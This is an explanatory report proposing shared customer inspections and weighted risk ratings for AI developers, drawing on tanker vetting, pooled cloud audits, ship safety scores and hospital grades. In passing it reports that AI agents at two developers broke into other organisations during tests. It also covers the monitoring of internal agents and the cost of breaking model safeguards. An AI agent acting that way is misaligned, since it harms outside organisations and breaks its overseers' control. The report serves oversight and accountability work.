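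CCAG audits what it calls security *of* the cloud, which includes the data centres, the provider's staff and their access to systems. Each bank remains responsible for security *in* the cloud, such as controlling which of its employees can open a file. This division is similar to the two layers of assurance that AIUC recommends for AI.

A bank can join an audit only if it already does business with the provider, has an unrestricted right to audit it, and supplies at least one auditor and one legal contact. The provider then waives its confidentiality agreements so that the banks can discuss their findings with one another. The banks agree on the most serious risks, write a detailed plan, and send the provider a formal letter with their first request for documents. After the fieldwork, they draft a report of factual observations, and the provider checks the facts before the report becomes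 final. Every bank can see all the evidence.

AWS says the group used the Cloud Security Alliance's list of cloud controls for its 2023 audit. Auditors chose areas such as access management, encryption, and how AWS makes and records changes to its systems. They looked at samples of evidence through a secure portal and on site at an Amazon headquarters in Virginia, and questioned AWS specialists. The 2024 audit ran from February to December and also covered how AWS responds to security incidents and supervises its own suppliers. AWS says the auditors did all of the fieldwork for that audit on site, at one location in Europe and one in North America. The 2020 audit of Google took about six months and was entirely remote because of the pandemic.

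Only the participants and their regulators see the results. Like a SIRE report, the final document contains observations. Each bank judges them against its own risks and follows up with the provider, either alone or through the group. Girg and Bahnemann write that members who did not join an audit may learn about its method but not its findings.

This secrecy makes CCAG hard for outsiders to evaluate. The public accounts come largely from the audited companies, which have used them to advertise their openness. AWS quotes the group's thanks for its cooperation but doesn't mention how many problems the auditors found or how quickly AWS fixed them. Dozens of banks keep lending their staff to the audits, which suggests they find them useful, although banks that must satisfy a regulator might take part even if they didn't.

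CCAG's first plans ruled out hiring an audit firm for the whole group. The banks wanted their own auditors to do the work, which avoids relying on a firm that might hope to win business from the provider. A group in London instead developed its pooled cloud audit with the accounting firm Grant Thornton, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *The WCIT and Grant Thornton collaborate on first global audit*.

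Neither approach has ended the duplication. FINOS, a group that promotes open-source software in finance, wrote in *Common Cloud Controls* (May 2026) that different teams at banks and insurers still ask the same questions about cloud services in different formats, with no meaningful gain in safety. A pooled audit removes repeated fieldwork, but a bank's security, legal and risk departments may each still send their own questionnaires.

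### A shared inspection of an AI developer

Customers of AI developers could choose questions and handle reports as SIRE does, and pool auditors as CCAG does. One inspection might run as follows.

1. The customers agree on a library of questions. Core questions would cover matters such as who can block a release and how the company guards its model weights, while others would vary from visit to visit. After July's break-in, customers could have added a campaign question for every developer about who reads the messages that AI agents send one another.
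2. The developer hands over its register of models, its incident log and the internal versions of its risk reports. A senior executive signs a declaration that they are complete, and the inspectors choose some of the claims to verify.
3. A common fund assigns the inspection team. Specialists like those at METR would test the models. Auditors on loan from customers could check access lists, release records and the dates on which warnings reached managers, since bank auditors already do similar work at cloud providers.
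4. The developer checks the draft for factual errors and attaches its comments within 14 days. It can ask the inspectors to remove details that would help an attacker or a rival, and they mark each removal. It can't edit or veto the findings, and if it ends the visit early, customers get the unfinished report.
5. Customers read the report through a secure viewer, while the most sensitive evidence stays with the developer. Each customer then decides which uses of the developer's models it will accept.

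This would give customers more than they have now, because the terms of publication have differed from one review to the next. Fixed rules about comments and publication would matter most in a year when a developer has something embarrassing to hide.

SIRE inspectors also don't necessarily count broken equipment against a ship if the crew has logged it in the company's defect system. They do count it if the law requires the equipment and nobody logged the fault. An AI inspection could similarly treat an incident that staff reported promptly as less serious than one that inspectors had to uncover, so that honest record-keeping wouldn't lower a developer's standing. Some incidents would be too serious for such leniency.

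A report on an AI developer couldn't stay current for 12 months, because the models change quickly. Customers might accept findings about governance for six months or a year, but findings about models and monitoring should probably expire after about three months, or sooner if the developer makes a major change. Inspectors could then update the expired parts without repeating the whole visit.

SIRE and CCAG treat small customers differently. Any company that regularly charters tankers can buy a SIRE report for the price of a restaurant meal, whereas CCAG shares results only with banks that supplied auditors. SIRE's approach helps more customers, but every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and a leak about an AI company's defences could do more damage than one about minor defects on a tanker. Customers that pay for the inspection could see the full report, and smaller ones could buy a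 version without the security details.

### Thousands of tankers and a few developers

Tanker operators apply to have their ships inspected because they want the oil companies' business, and a ship without a recent report is hard to charter. A frontier AI developer can find plenty of customers without an inspection. AI buyers would therefore have to start more like the banks, by writing a right of access into their contracts.

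An oil company that rejects one tanker can charter another, perhaps from the same operator. A customer that rejects an AI developer loses access to all of that company's models and has only a few comparable suppliers left. This will tempt customers to play down a bad report. The lack of alternatives is also a reason for inspectors to report on specific practices and products, so that a customer can restrict one use, such as agents with access to payments, and keep the rest.

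SIRE is also a better model for inspecting products than for inspecting companies. Its inspectors mainly examine how a crew runs a ship. To assess management ashore, oil companies rely on a separate programme in which operators assess themselves, though SIRE inspectors verify a few of their claims. At an AI developer, the equivalent of management ashore includes release decisions and internal research systems that a customer can't test, and July's failures were in these areas. CCAG, which goes into the provider's offices and examines its staff and systems, is a closer match for inspecting a developer.

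There are so few AI developers that inspectors could examine each one much more thoroughly than they can a ship. The average SIRE inspector handled about 50 ships in 2025, so a visit can't take long. A team that inspected two AI developers a year could spend months at each. But half a dozen companies are too few to show statistically which findings predict accidents, and researchers still struggle to do that with data on hundreds of thousands of ship arrivals. Customers would have to judge a finding by how it could lead to harm, with help from records of near misses. OCIMF removes names from inspection data before it studies trends internally, but doing the same for AI developers would hide little, because anyone who knew the industry would quickly guess which developer was meant.

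Rules on conflicts of interest would also need rewriting. An inspector who divided a year's work equally among three developers would already exceed SIRE's limit of a quarter for any one operator. Following the advice not to return to the same ship within 12 months would soon use up the few qualified teams. Replacing part of each team every year would be more workable.

Repeat checks by a second team matter more for AI developers than for tankers. A poor tanker inspector might mislead the readers of 50 reports out of more than 24,000, but if the only team inspecting OpenAI missed a serious problem, its report would mislead every customer in the scheme. The second team shouldn't see the first team's conclusions.

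## Turning evidence into a weighted risk rating

A bank that receives long inspection reports on three AI developers still has to choose between them. Most customers would want someone to turn the findings into a rating. Whoever does so has to decide how much each finding matters, and that decision can change which developer ranks first.

### The weighted sum

Raters usually start from a weighted sum. They score each developer from 0 to 100 on several dimensions, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results:

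R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

R is the rating, each s is a score, and each w is the share of the rating that depends on that score. Suppose inspectors have scored three imaginary developers:

| Dimension | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | 80 | 60 | 75 |
| Testing | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| Control of internal models | 30 | 60 | Unknown |
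| Incident response | 60 | 55 | 65 |

If every weight is 0.25, A gets 60 and B gets 58.75. But a customer who remembers July's break-ins might give control of internal models a weight of 0.4 and the other dimensions 0.2 each. Then

A = 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 54

B = 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 55 = 59

and B comes first on the same evidence. In fact the order flips as soon as the weight on internal models passes 0.28, if the other dimensions share the rest equally. A rater who announces that A is better is relying on a difference of 0.03 in one weight.

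Weights also determine how much a gain in one category offsets a loss in another. A developer that loses 10 points on internal models can make up for it by gaining 10 on testing if the weights are equal, but would have to gain 20 under the second set of weights.

Weighting all criteria equally is also a judgement. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga and colleagues (2024) proposed grading developers' safety policies on unweighted criteria, but conceded that the criteria were unlikely to be equally important. A rater can't avoid choosing weights, but it can publish the score on each criterion so that customers such as banks and hospitals can apply their own.

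### Gates, missing scores and error

A weighted sum lets a developer offset a serious weakness with strengths in other areas. Customers can prevent this with a gate, a minimum score the developer must meet regardless of its other scores. If the gate for control of internal models is 40, A fails under either set of weights. A gate seems right for this dimension, because a good release procedure doesn't stop an unreleased model from breaking into another company.

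A gate set at 40 fails a developer that scores 39 and passes one that scores 41, though no inspector could reliably tell them apart. Raters can reduce this problem by basing the gate on a fact that inspectors can check, such as whether monitoring covers every internal agent. Customers also need to keep gates few, or no supplier will pass them all.

Developer C hasn't let anyone examine its internal models. If the rater ignores the gap and averages the other three scores, C gets 71.7 and comes first, but if the rater counts the gap as zero, C gets 53.75 and comes last. When gaps are ignored, any developer can raise its rating by withholding a score that is below the average of its others. A would go from 60 to 70 by withholding its worst score. Counting gaps as zero removes this incentive but treats missing information as proof of failure, and American hospitals have sued a rater over this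 practice.

The rater could instead publish a range. With equal weights, C's rating must lie between 53.75 and 78.75, and C rates higher than A if its missing score is above 25. A customer can then judge whether a developer that refuses inspection is likely to score that high. If the dimension has a gate, C can't pass until someone has inspected it. Raters could treat expired inspection findings the same way.

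Even the known scores contain errors. Suppose each could easily be 10 points too high or too low (a standard deviation of 10), and the errors are independent. The error in an average of four scores is then 10 ÷ √4 = 5 points, and the error in the difference between two developers is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A leads B by only 1.25 points, so the chance that A is better is about 57 percent, and a rater should put them in the same band.

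### How RightShip scores ships

The ship assessor RightShip combines fixed rules with a statistical model. According to RightShip's *Safety Score Methodology*, a ship under sanctions scores 0. A ship that breaks a yes-or-no rule about good practice scores 1 or 2, and if it breaks several, the lowest score applies. For each rule, the owner is given a way to resolve a breach.

A ship that breaks no rule scores between 3 and 5 in the model. The model has six sub-scores and covers more than 20 safety considerations. It uses five years of history for the ship, the company that manages its safety, the classification society that certifies it and the country where it is registered. A score of 5 indicates best practice over those five years.

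Charterers are supposed to use the score as a first indication and then request a full vetting for the particular cargo and voyage. RightShip's specialists may still recommend a ship that scored 1 or 2 if its manager gives them satisfactory information. They can't recommend a ship that scored 0, so the sanctions rule is the only one that always excludes a ship.

This score replaced RightShip's Risk Rating, which predicted how likely a ship was to have an incident in the next 12 months. IBJ's *RightShip launches new safety score* (2020) reports that in June 2020 the company announced a replacement that would be easier to explain and would include only factors within the operator's control. The new score went live in February 2021, according to Xinde Marine News' *RightShip announces new Safety Score and Platform are now live* (2021). It left out a ship's size, type, builder and age. Splash247's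 *RightShip scraps ratings system in favour of new safety score* interpreted the change as a step back from prediction and a move towards shipowners by a company that big charterers had founded.

Shipowners had reasonable grounds for wanting the change. The law firm Kennedys warns that an unjustified rating from a "black box" can bring an owner more inspections or higher insurance premiums, and some charterers also write vetting requirements into their contracts. Owners can't fix faults they can't see, and they can't change a ship's age. But a charterer wants to know how likely the ship is to have an accident, whoever is responsible for the cause. Knapp and colleagues estimated that inspections of older and larger ships saved more, so age and size probably do help predict risk. People can also check a prediction against later events, which they can't do with a summary of past performance.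 If the rating gives each of 1,000 ships a 2 percent chance of an incident within the year, about 20 of them should have one.

RightShip has since given age a larger role through its rules. Older dry cargo ships need a valid RightShip inspection, and those without one drop to 2 out of 5. The age threshold has been falling in steps from 14 years. It reached 11 in July 2026 and will reach 10.5 in January 2027. RightShip therefore gives a ship a low score when information is missing, rather than ignoring the gap or counting it as zero, and the owner can raise the score by arranging an inspection.

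The same approach could help with AI, with the capability of a developer's models taking the place of a ship's age. More capable models make mistakes more dangerous, even when the company's practices are good. METR based its verdict on Anthropic mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which a rating of practices alone would miss. Customers could require a fresh inspection when an internal model passes a set level of capability, and lower the rating if the developer refused. They wouldn't need to mark a developer down for building a better model.

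Since August 2025, RightShip's score has weighted the faults that port inspectors find by severity, instead of just counting them. A rater of AI developers should do this from the start, because a late form is not as bad as an unmonitored agent with access to sensitive data. RightShip also compares ships with one another, so retraining its scoring model can change a ship's score when nothing on board has changed. That is tolerable with thousands of ships. Fixed standards make more sense for rating six AI developers, because if they were compared with one another, one would always come last even if all were excellent.

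### Scoring what developers promise

SaferAI, a French non-profit, publishes the most detailed weighted rating of AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) uses it to score twelve companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance.

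Each criterion gets one of seven scores. A policy that doesn't mention the matter gets 0 percent, a partial treatment with few details gets 25, and a thorough one with minor gaps gets 75. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the policies first, two more reviewed the scores, and SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores. A developer or customer who disagrees with a score can point to the exact step that seems wrong.

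Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. But a company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting their competitors' written policies. Customers can use these policies when choosing gates. For example, a developer would struggle to argue that annual external audits of its policy are impossible, because G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has promised them.

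The weights deserve as much attention as the scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) reproduces part of SaferAI's calculation from July 2025. The criterion on covering the risks known from the literature accounts for

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.05

or 5 percent of a company's rating. A commitment not to interfere with what outsiders find when they search for unknown risks accounts for

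0.25 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.34 ≈ 0.005

or half a percent. Customers who depend on independent inspectors would probably want to reverse that order, or make non-interference a gate.

Such a gate would also show the limits of scoring documents. All twelve companies scored zero on a related criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without suppression. Yet Anthropic has since given METR the right to publish critical findings without Anthropic's approval. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underrate a company that does more than it promises and overrate one that does less. They give the example of xAI, which committed to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The method also can't detect whether a threshold is too high or an auditor too weak, because it checks whether a policy describes a process, not whether the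 process is good.

Scorers' judgement can also change the results. Meta scored 69 percent in July 2025 on risk modelling, the part of the rating that covers how a danger could turn into harm, but 41 percent in the later study. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having changed their policies during the study, which suggests that the scorers had reconsidered. The 28-point drop lowered Meta's overall rating by 2.8 points (0.25 × 0.40 × 28). Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, so their order means very little.

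A customer scheme should also prevent a rater from advising the companies it rates. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third in its ratings with 24 percent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses its role, and the scoring may have been fair, but people who know the criteria can easily write a policy that meets them.

Developers have a more fundamental objection to ratings that reward firm promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally from the third version of its policy. It presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The research organisation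 GovAI concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is on balance better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow.

GovAI's point is a good reason not to rate promises on their own. Customers still lose something when a developer drops a promise, because they can no longer hold the developer to it. The best solution is to score conduct separately from promises. An inspector with access to release records could check whether a developer kept its commitments, and a developer that kept a modest promise should score higher than one that broke an ambitious promise.

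SaferAI's study covered Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates this change. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the study is a better guide to the method than to each company's current rating.

### Grading by expert panel

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader rating that relies less on calculation. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblowing policies, military work and positions on regulation.

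Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators within a domain however they liked. The Institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight.

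This method lets experts notice things that a checklist would miss, but outsiders can't reconstruct the grades. The individual experts' marks are confidential, so a customer doesn't know how closely they agreed about a company. Scores published to two decimal places are therefore misleading near the grade boundaries. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, a difference too small to matter. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the results table and as a C+ in the accompanying text, so a bank that required a C+ couldn't tell whether OpenAI qualified.

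The order at the top depends less on the weights than these examples suggest. Going by the letter grades, Anthropic did at least as well as OpenAI in every domain, OpenAI at least as well as Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind better than Meta. Almost any choice of domain weights would therefore keep these four in the same order. OpenAI, which narrowly led in risk assessment, could pass Anthropic only if that domain had nearly all the weight.

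Gates would make more difference. No company scored above D+ in existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling extremely capable models, so a gate at C would exclude all nine. The same gate in governance would leave only Anthropic and OpenAI.

Averages can also hide bad news. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the experts thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, so a customer who tracked only the grade would have seen no change.

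The Institute acknowledges its lack of access. It assumes companies' official reports are true, and often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It doesn't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely publish this, so its ratings largely omit one of the most important dimensions for rating a developer. Some indicators also measure cooperation or opinion more than safety, such as whether a company answered the survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Customers might reasonably give these indicators zero weight.

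Mistral, the French developer that came last with 0.33, told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to building AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection is fair for some indicators, because a company can't easily stop people from removing the safeguards of a model that runs on their own computers. But the company can publish a safety policy, which Mistral had committed to do in 2024 and still hadn't done. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open models also came out worst in a December comparison of how models behave as agents. Open models may simply be riskier in ways the customer has to manage itself.

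### Where the ratings agree

Five large developers appear in both ratings. The table adds the results of FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI, a research group, tested four models in July to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

| Developer | SaferAI's study | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Cost of breaking the safeguards |
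|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | No general method found below about $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | No general method found below about $14,000 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | Not tested |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | Under $300 |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | Under $300, and $24 in its weakest area |

SaferAI and the Institute rank the five in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. The rank correlation is 0.9, where 1 is complete agreement. Stelling and colleagues attribute the swap to their narrower focus, since Meta's policy had more explicit commitments on risk modelling, whereas the other ratings also count research and model cards. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

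This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety policies. Both raters also rely mostly on what companies choose to publish, so they tend to rate a developer highly if it writes well about safety. If two banks each consulted a different rating, their opinions would not be independent.

FAR.AI's tests provide a more independent comparison, because the testers attacked the models themselves. The results support the high positions of Anthropic and OpenAI and the low position of xAI. The expert panel put Google close to OpenAI, but its model's safeguards were about as easy to break as xAI's. Both results could be right, because a company can have respectable policies and research and still sell a product with weak protections. A customer scheme should therefore report the product and the developer separately, since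 averaging them would give Google a middling mark that was accurate for neither.

### Whether a rating predicts incidents

None of these ratings includes a test of whether highly rated companies later have fewer serious incidents. Stelling and colleagues assume that a better policy goes with lower risk when they discuss possible safety improvements. The Institute uses past incidents as an indicator in its grades, so testing the grades against those same incidents would be circular. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

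Even in shipping, which has far more data, the evidence is mixed. RightShip's chief maritime officer told Xinde Marine News that a ship's performance in the company's inspections correlates strongly with its risk of detentions and incidents. That is encouraging, but it concerns the inspections, not the Safety Score, and the company has a commercial interest in both. By contrast, Heij and Knapp found a weak link between detentions and serious incidents.

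July's break-ins accidentally tested the AI Safety Index, because they became known after the experts had finished grading. The two highest-rated companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations during tests, and OpenAI had come first in risk assessment. On a simple count of incidents, then, the index did badly. But these companies also have some of the most capable models, test them heavily, and publish more than most about what goes wrong. Any fair test has to account for how much each company's models do and how likely the company is to notice and report a failure.

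The experts' written comments were more useful than their grades. They had noted that outside testing at OpenAI finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company assess the risks of internal use beforehand. Weeks later, the break-in at Hugging Face came mainly from an internal model. One apt warning among dozens of recommendations proves little, but a customer would have learned more from it than from OpenAI's C+. Ratings should come with the two or three findings that most affected them.

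A proper statistical test would take years. Suppose three well-rated developers have one serious incident a year each, and three poorly rated ones have two each. After a year the totals would be about three and six. If the groups were equally safe, chance would still give the poorly rated group six or more of nine incidents about a quarter of the time. At the same rates, that probability would take roughly four years to fall below 5 percent, and by then every model and many of the practices would have changed.

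Raters can learn faster from smaller events such as near misses, lapses in monitoring and late warnings, which happen more often than break-ins. The incident log that inspectors need would record these events. But a careless company may log fewer of them, so inspectors would have to check the log against raw monitoring data before anyone used it to test a rating. Raters could also attach a forecast to each rating, as RightShip used to do, such as a 20 percent chance that the developer will have an incident of a defined kind within 12 months. Customers could then compare the forecasts with what happened and give less weight to raters who were usually wrong.

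## When a supplier refuses to take part: hospital safety grades

An AI developer that expects a bad rating can refuse the inspection, and the rater then has to decide what to publish about it. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that large employers set up to rate American hospitals, has faced such refusals for years. In 2024 it responded by giving very low marks to hospitals that declined its survey. Participation rose, but five hospitals sued over the marks and won.

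### A rating scheme built by employers

American companies pay for much of their employees' hospital care, and in the 1990s they had no good way to judge what they were buying. Leapfrog Group's *History* traces the organisation to a dinner of business leaders in 1998. A year later, the Institute of Medicine estimated that preventable hospital errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, founded Leapfrog in November 2000. Leapfrog Group's *From the 2009 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* describes the organisation's method as the "collective leverage of large purchasers".

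In its first survey, in 2001, Leapfrog Group asked hospitals whether doctors ordered drugs through a computer system that catches mistakes, whether specialists staffed the intensive care unit, and whether the hospital did enough high-risk operations to do them safely. About 200 hospitals answered. That number reached 1,244 in 2009 and is now over 2,200. Hospitals pay nothing to take part, and Leapfrog bars them from its board.

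In 2012 Leapfrog began publishing letter grades from A to F twice a year. It graded general hospitals whether or not they had answered the survey, so an employer could compare most hospitals in a city.

According to Leapfrog Group's *About the Grade*, a grade draws on up to 22 measures. Half of it depends on outcomes, such as infections or surgical sponges left inside patients, and half on how the hospital works, including its staffing and prescribing system. A panel of experts weights each measure by the strength of the evidence, the room for improvement and the impact on patients. Some of the data come from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and the rest from the survey. Leapfrog converts the total into a letter. In 2016, *President and CEO Leah Binder Shares Statement Supporting CMS’ 5-Star Ratings* put the cutoff for an A at 3.164 and for an F at 2.014. In spring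 2025, 32 percent of hospitals got an A, 35 percent a C and fewer than 1 percent an F, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group releases Hospital Safety Grades, defying Tenet Healthcare legal threat*.

Leapfrog encourages employers to design health plans that steer staff away from badly graded hospitals, and encourages insurers to pay those hospitals less (Hwang, Derk and colleagues, 2014, *Hospital Patient Safety Grades May Misrepresent Hospital Performance*). It also gives employers a calculator that converts grades into dollar costs. At that time, the calculator added $1,845 to the cost of each admission to a hospital graded C or lower, compared with one graded A. An employer with 1,000 such admissions a year could tell its finance director that errors were costing about $1.8 million. A current version also estimates avoidable deaths among the people the employer insures (Leapfrog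 Group, 2023).

### Whether the ratings measure safety

Early evidence on the survey was discouraging. Leslie Kernisan and colleagues compared hospitals' answers about safe practices with deaths among 1.7 million patients. HealthDay's *Safe Practice Scores Do Not Add Up to Fewer Patient Deaths* reports that the study covered 155 of the 1,075 hospitals that completed the 2006 survey. Death rates were 1.97, 2.04, 1.96 and 2.00 percent from the lowest-scoring quarter of hospitals to the highest, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2009). One of the researchers, Adams Dudley, warned in a comment on HealthBlawg (2009) that the team had tested only one of the survey's four parts, and that another study had linked the other three to mortality.

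Self-reporting is a likely reason for the weak result. Researchers at the University of Michigan later found that more than half of the hospitals gave themselves perfect marks on most safe practices, and that these marks had little to do with measured infection rates. Gavin's *Honesty May Not Be the Best Policy for Hospital Safety Grades* explains that the hand hygiene measure at the time recorded whether a hospital had hand-washing protocols, not how often staff washed their hands. Ready's *Self-Reported Quality Measures Don’t Add Up, Study Says* (2017) reports Leapfrog's reply that it "goes to extreme lengths" to verify survey data, but verifying that a protocol exists doesn't show that staff follow it.

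The letter grades are better at identifying the worst hospitals than at separating the rest. Andrew Gonzalez and Amir Ghaferi linked the grades to Medicare records and found that hospitals with a D or F had worse outcomes, including more deaths, but that A, B and C hospitals barely differed, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital safety scores* (2015). An employer that moved its business from a B hospital to an A hospital may therefore have gained very little. Grades also depend on the grader. *Hospital Rating Organizations’ Quality and Patient Safety Scores* compared Leapfrog's letters with Medicare's one-to-five stars and found that the two differed by at least one step for 70 percent of hospitals. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the two systems measure different things and give top marks at different rates.

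### Whether the ratings improve safety

Leapfrog has promoted computerised prescribing longer than any other practice. In 2003, 3.7 percent of the 842 hospitals surveyed had a system that met Leapfrog's standard, according to *Usage of CPOE steadily increasing, Leapfrog says*. WUSF's *Florida hospitals surge to seventh nationally in Leapfrog's spring safety grades* (2026) reports that 90 percent of hospitals met the standard by 2025.

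In Healthcare IT News' *CPOE*, Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, credited the spread of these systems mainly to a federal programme that began paying hospitals to adopt electronic records in 2011. Leapfrog contributed a test of whether the systems work. Hospital staff enter made-up patients and drug orders, based on real cases in which patients came to serious harm, and record whether the computer warns them. The test also includes harmless orders, to catch hospitals that report a warning for everything. In *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) found that the average score rose from 54 percent in 2009 to 66 percent in 2018, while the number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812.

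This test provides the best evidence that a public rating changed behaviour. In 2017 Leapfrog introduced a cut-off score of 50 percent. Hospitals above it were labelled "Full Demonstration of Safety Standards", and those just below it received the weaker label "Substantial Demonstration". Hospitals scoring 49 and 51 percent are nearly identical, so any difference in what they did next probably came from the label. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) found that hospitals just below the cut-off improved by 8.4 percentage points more over the following year than those just above it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 16.8, but it stayed positive in all 60 versions of the analysis. The clearest gains were in simple warnings, such as those about allergies.

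Holmgren and Bates suggest that hospitals could respond quickly because the test was narrow and almost entirely within their control. A manager who sees only an overall C has much less idea what to fix. A rater of AI developers could run a similar test by planting forbidden actions in an internal agent's logs and publishing the share that the company's monitors catch.

### How Leapfrog scored hospitals that refused

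Hospitals give practical reasons for declining the survey. Binder said it takes two weeks of staff time. Zikos and Kato, in *Factors associated with participation in the Leapfrog Groups annual survey*, studied 441 hospitals in the Midwest and found that larger ones were more likely to respond. After adjusting for size, staffing and teaching status, they found no significant link between responding and death rates or infections. This is evidence against the assumption that hospitals refuse in order to hide poor results. However, the study compared responses from 2024 with outcomes from about 2018, and hospitals may have improved or deteriorated in between.

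Leapfrog at first filled the gaps with other data and estimates. Hwang and colleagues looked at 17 prestigious hospitals that had not taken part, and recalculated their grades as if they had earned average marks on the missing measures. Fifteen scores rose, eight of them enough to earn a better letter grade. The Michigan researchers, however, found that hospitals with less than perfect safety practices often got a better grade by not taking part. Both findings can be true, because a single rule for filling gaps will be too harsh on good hospitals and too lenient on bad ones.

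The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) describes how Leapfrog then changed its scoring of hospitals that did not take part. Four measures were at issue: computerised prescribing, bar codes for checking medication, intensive care staffing and hand hygiene. Until 2024, Leapfrog gave a non-participating hospital its own most recent score or, on three of the four measures, the average for similar hospitals. Leapfrog saw that this let hospitals benefit from the work of those that took part. From autumn 2024, it gave a hospital with no recent score the lowest mark that any participant had earned on each measure. Those marks were 15, 25, 5 and 15 out of 100, a total of 60 out of 400, compared with 362 for the average participant.

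The low marks also counted for more, because Leapfrog drops three other survey measures when a hospital doesn't answer and spreads their weight over the remaining measures in that half of the grade.

| Part of the grade | Hospital takes part | Hospital refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 50% | 50% |
| Practices measured from Medicare data | 15% | 19% |
| The four disputed measures | 24% | 31% |
| Three other survey measures | 11% | Dropped |

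The weight on the disputed measures rises to 24 × 50 ÷ 39, or about 31 percent. A hospital that refused therefore had almost a third of its grade set without any current evidence.

Five hospitals in Palm Beach County, all owned by the Tenet chain, had left the survey during the pandemic. They last took part in 2021, when they scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures. After the change, Palm Beach Gardens Medical Center fell from a C to an F. By spring 2025, three of the five had an F and two had a D.

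Survey participation was 64 percent in 2023. It rose from 73 to 79 percent after the change, according to the court's figures. So the penalty probably worked, though some of the increase since 2023 seems to have come before it.

### The Florida ruling

The hospitals sued in April 2025 under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. A practice is deceptive under this law if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The hospitals dropped their claim for damages before trial and asked only for an injunction.

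Leapfrog argued that hospitals stay silent to hide poor performance, and that it was right to stop rewarding them. It compared the low marks to those of a student who answers an exam question correctly but doesn't show the working. It also said that refusal doesn't automatically lower a grade, since more than 400 hospitals had declined the survey and still earned better grades than these five. In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder on Hospital Safety Grade*, Binder (2025) argued that Medicare data showed preventable suffering at the five hospitals.

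The hospitals replied that a mark for hand hygiene should reflect their actual hand hygiene. Their chief executives testified that the grades had driven patients away. One patient with an open fracture left West Boca Medical Center against medical advice after his daughter read its grade. At St. Mary's, the share of people who would choose the hospital fell from 78 to 55 percent in less than a year. The executives had an interest in the outcome, but if their testimony is even roughly right, a bad grade can do a supplier considerable harm. Most of the pressure they described came from patients and the press. There was less evidence of pressure from purchasers, although Humana Military, which manages health plans for military families, had written to several of the hospitals about their safety performance.

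In March 2026, Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals. He rejected the exam comparison, noting that the hospitals had never enrolled in the class. He found the grades deceptive because Leapfrog had told the public that they reflected safety, "not whether they complete the Leapfrog Survey". An expert witness said a reader needed 23 clicks to reach the footnote about assigned scores. Only about 3 percent of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the full method, which Leapfrog had also wrongly described as peer-reviewed.

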